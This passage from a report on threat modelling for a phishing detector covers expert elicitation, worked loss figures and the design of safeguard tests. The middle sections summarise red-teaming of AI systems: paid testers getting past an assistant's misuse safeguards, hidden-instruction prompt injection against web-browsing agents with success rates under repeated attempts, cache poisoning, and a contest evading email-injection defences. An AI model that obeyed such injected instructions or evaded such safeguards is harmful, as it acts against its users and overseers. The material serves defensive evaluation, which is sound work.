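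1. The organiser picks people with different kinds of knowledge, such as a fraud investigator, an engineer who maintains the detector and someone who has responded to state intrusions.
2. Everyone answers the same question about something that could in principle be counted. "How many campaigns will state teams run against our users in the next 12 months?" works better than "Is the threat from states high, medium or low?"
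3. Each person privately writes down a lowest plausible figure, a highest and a best guess, with reasons.
4. The organiser shows the answers without names. The group discusses the reasons, and each person privately revises their figures.
5. The organiser combines the final answers and keeps the individual ones.

Some organisers also ask test questions whose answers they already know, such as how many new phishing domains appeared in the week after the last update. If someone is 90% sure of each range they give for these questions, but only half of the ranges contain the right answer, their ranges for the other questions are probably too narrow too. The organiser can widen them or give them less weight.

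The decision can depend on how the organiser combines the answers. Suppose three experts estimate that the state team will make 0.05, 0.5 and 2 attempts a year. The average is 0.85, just above break-even, so B would save $153,000 and the operator should buy it. The median is 0.5, at which B would save $90,000 and the operator shouldn't buy it. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct figure for an expected loss, but here it depends almost entirely on the expert who said 2, which an operator that recorded only the average couldn't tell.

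The record should therefore include each estimate and the reason for the disagreement. Perhaps the expert who said 2 counted any campaign that touched one of the operator's users, while the one who said 0.05 counted only campaigns aimed at this operator. In that case, a clearer question would resolve the disagreement. If the experts disagree about facts, the operator may be able to look up the answer. Any disagreement that remains should stay in the threat model as a range.

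FRAME's three experts filled in a single questionnaire together instead of scoring separately, so readers can't tell whether they would have given individual scores as different as 7 and 10 where the joint score is 9.

### Turning a profile into a test

The chances of success in the example are also guesses, but the operator can test them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers who want to test safeguards against misuse of their models:

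1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally including which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep attackers out altogether, and some keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting it or checking it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
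5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and preferably let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

The steps apply to a phishing detector with almost no changes. The attacker named in the first step determines who should do the testing in the third step and for how long.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work this out for an imaginary developer of an AI assistant. Some of them work at the institute. Their attacker is a novice who acts alone, has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The testers should be at least as capable as this novice in every respect:

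- The developer hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, and also pays members of the public who succeed.
- Contractors get a wage plus a bonus for success and own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the test to go well. The developer drops those who do much worse than the rest.
- Testers may submit anything and choose the easiest requests first. They also get a cash budget and may use whatever the novice could, including other AI models and methods for sale on black markets.
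- They know at least as much about the safeguards as the novice would.

The developer doesn't ban testers' accounts during the main test, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for weaknesses. Instead, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account.

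The resulting curve shows how much time testers needed to get a given number of harmful requests answered. Clymer and colleagues combine it with an estimate of how long novices would persist, so the threat model covers both the technical and behavioural sides. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the project takes 20 days without safeguards. If testers spent 30 days evading the safeguards to get those answers, the novice would need 50 days in total. If half of all novices would keep going for 20 days but only a tenth would last 50, the safeguards stop four out of five novices who would otherwise have finished.

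This calculation assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose assumptions that err towards overstating the risk.

The operator of the phishing detector could set up three tests in the same way. The figures are again invented, and the amounts of money exclude wages.

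| | Kit buyers | Fraud group | State team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | two people with no experience of machine learning | three web developers, one of whom has investigated fraud | five specialists in attacks on learned models |
| Starting access | a browser and current kits | the same, plus the logo recogniser | a full copy of the detector |
| Hours each | 8 | 80 | 500 |
| Money | $300 | $20,000 | $300,000 |
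| Pages per campaign | 5, with no changes after a block | 100, revised after each block | unlimited in private, then 5 live |

All three groups need the AI tools that attackers can buy. They should also start with whatever their attacker already knows. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* suggests giving testers the steps the attacker wouldn't need help with, so that a test of later steps doesn't fail at an earlier one.

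Small tests give imprecise estimates. If the testers who play kit buyers succeed in two campaigns out of 40, the estimated success rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. Expected losses to kit buyers could then be anywhere from about $24,000 to $680,000. Even at the bottom of that range, Fix A would still be worth buying because of its effect on the fraud group.

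### Five attempts or a hundred

The number of attempts in a test reflects an assumption about the attacker's resources and what happens after a failure. Someone who loses an account or alerts the victim with each failure may get about five tries, while someone with money, plenty of accounts and a few weeks can make a hundred. A test that stops at five would make the defence look much safer than it is against the second attacker, because a method that works only 2% of the time will probably succeed at least once in a hundred tries.

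If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. *LaCache* (2026), a paper on storing a language model's answers and reusing them for similar questions, applies this formula to attackers who try to plant entries in the store. When q is 0.42%, the chance of success is 2.1% with five attempts, 19% with 50, and 50% with about 164. Making that many attempts would make the attacker much easier to spot.

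The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested this on seven web-browsing AI agents and 1,024 tasks. Attackers can hijack such agents by hiding instructions in a page. The original hidden instructions worked on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the instructions and make up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to between 31% and 95%.

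| Agent's model | One attempt | 64 attempts, by the formula | 64 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

The formula's estimate is too low for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, probably because revised attacks work better than the original. It is too high for Sonnet 5, probably because every version of the attack failed on some tasks, so an attacker who failed once was likely to fail again. An operator therefore can't run five attempts and use the formula to calculate the result for a hundred.

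The results also depended on the attacker's goal. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 41% of the time when they only had to change the agent's answer, and 8% of the time when they had to make the agent change something in an application. A tester who doesn't know the attacker's goal could report either figure.

Counting attempts can also reveal differences between defences that attackers eventually beat. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest in which teams tried to get malicious emails past several defences, successful teams had first made an average of 89 submissions against a text classifier, 159 against a detector called TaskTracker and 506 against a language model acting as judge. A test of five attempts would probably have shown little difference between the three. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty. The spread was also wide (a standard deviation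 of 426 for the classifier), which suggests that a few very persistent teams raised the average and most needed fewer tries.

The state team in the example gets unlimited private attempts but only five live ones. A limit on live queries would barely affect it, because it does nearly all its work on its own copy of the detector. The fraud group has no copy of the whole detector, so the same limit could reduce its 20% chance of success considerably.

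### When to revise the threat model

A test result goes out of date sooner once a defence is in use, because many more people are looking for weaknesses and some will share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers to keep working after release, searching the internet and black markets as attackers would. In their worked example, the developer corrects the safeguards or restricts access within a month of a warning that risk will exceed its limit.

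Whether a month is fast enough depends on how long attackers take. Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation with example figures in which someone published a method that defeated every safeguard. Risk passed the limit about three months later, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. They say that the one-month figure is arbitrary and that their approach works poorly when an attacker can do harm quickly. A phishing campaign may be over within hours, so the operator of a phishing detector would have to respond to a new kit the same day. A month might be soon enough to respond to signs that a state team is preparing an attack.

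Besides fixed reviews, perhaps every three months, some events should prompt the operator to redo the estimates:

- It deploys a fix, since the old attempt and success rates describe attackers' reaction to the old defence.
- The model, its training data or its list of exempt sites leaks.
- A new tool makes a method cheap that used to need a specialist.
- The detector starts protecting a new kind of target, such as government staff.
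- Attackers return after a block much faster than before.

Fix A would trigger the first of these. If it works, kit campaigns may fall from 2,000 a year to 500, or the buyers may move to kits that share no code with the old ones. The operator should write down beforehand which outcome it expects, so that it can tell later whether the threat model was right.

### The charge of false precision

Multiplying three guesses gives a number that looks like a measurement. FRAME reports scores such as 7.389 that are based partly on answers like "easy" and "medium". A manager who sees "$900,000" may forget that it assumes half an attempt a year, and a security team that wants Fix B can get it by arguing for one attempt a year instead. Choosing pessimistic figures throughout doesn't solve the problem, because, as Clymer and colleagues warn, overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burden companies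 for no reason.

They call their own model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. The example partly supports this. An operator who rated the state team "high risk" would be making the same guess about attempts without stating it, and nobody could tell that the choice of B depends on it. With the numbers written down, the question becomes whether a state team attacks more or less often than once every 14 months. People can look for evidence about that, for instance by asking similar companies or a national cybersecurity agency.

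B would lose $141,000 or $60,000 a year under two of the experts' estimates and gain $210,000 under the third. If the three estimates are equally likely to be right, the average gain is only $3,000 a year. An operator who knew the true rate would buy B only in the third case, for an average gain of $70,000 a year. Reliable evidence about the rate would therefore be worth up to $67,000 a year, and the operator should probably spend some money on getting it before spending $150,000 on B.

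Changing the inputs tests only the attackers already in the table. Trying different numbers of attempts for the state team, for example, wouldn't reveal that the table is missing a disgruntled contractor who labels the training pages. To find missing attackers, someone has to go back to the system diagram and ask, for each point where a person can change something, which row that person belongs to.
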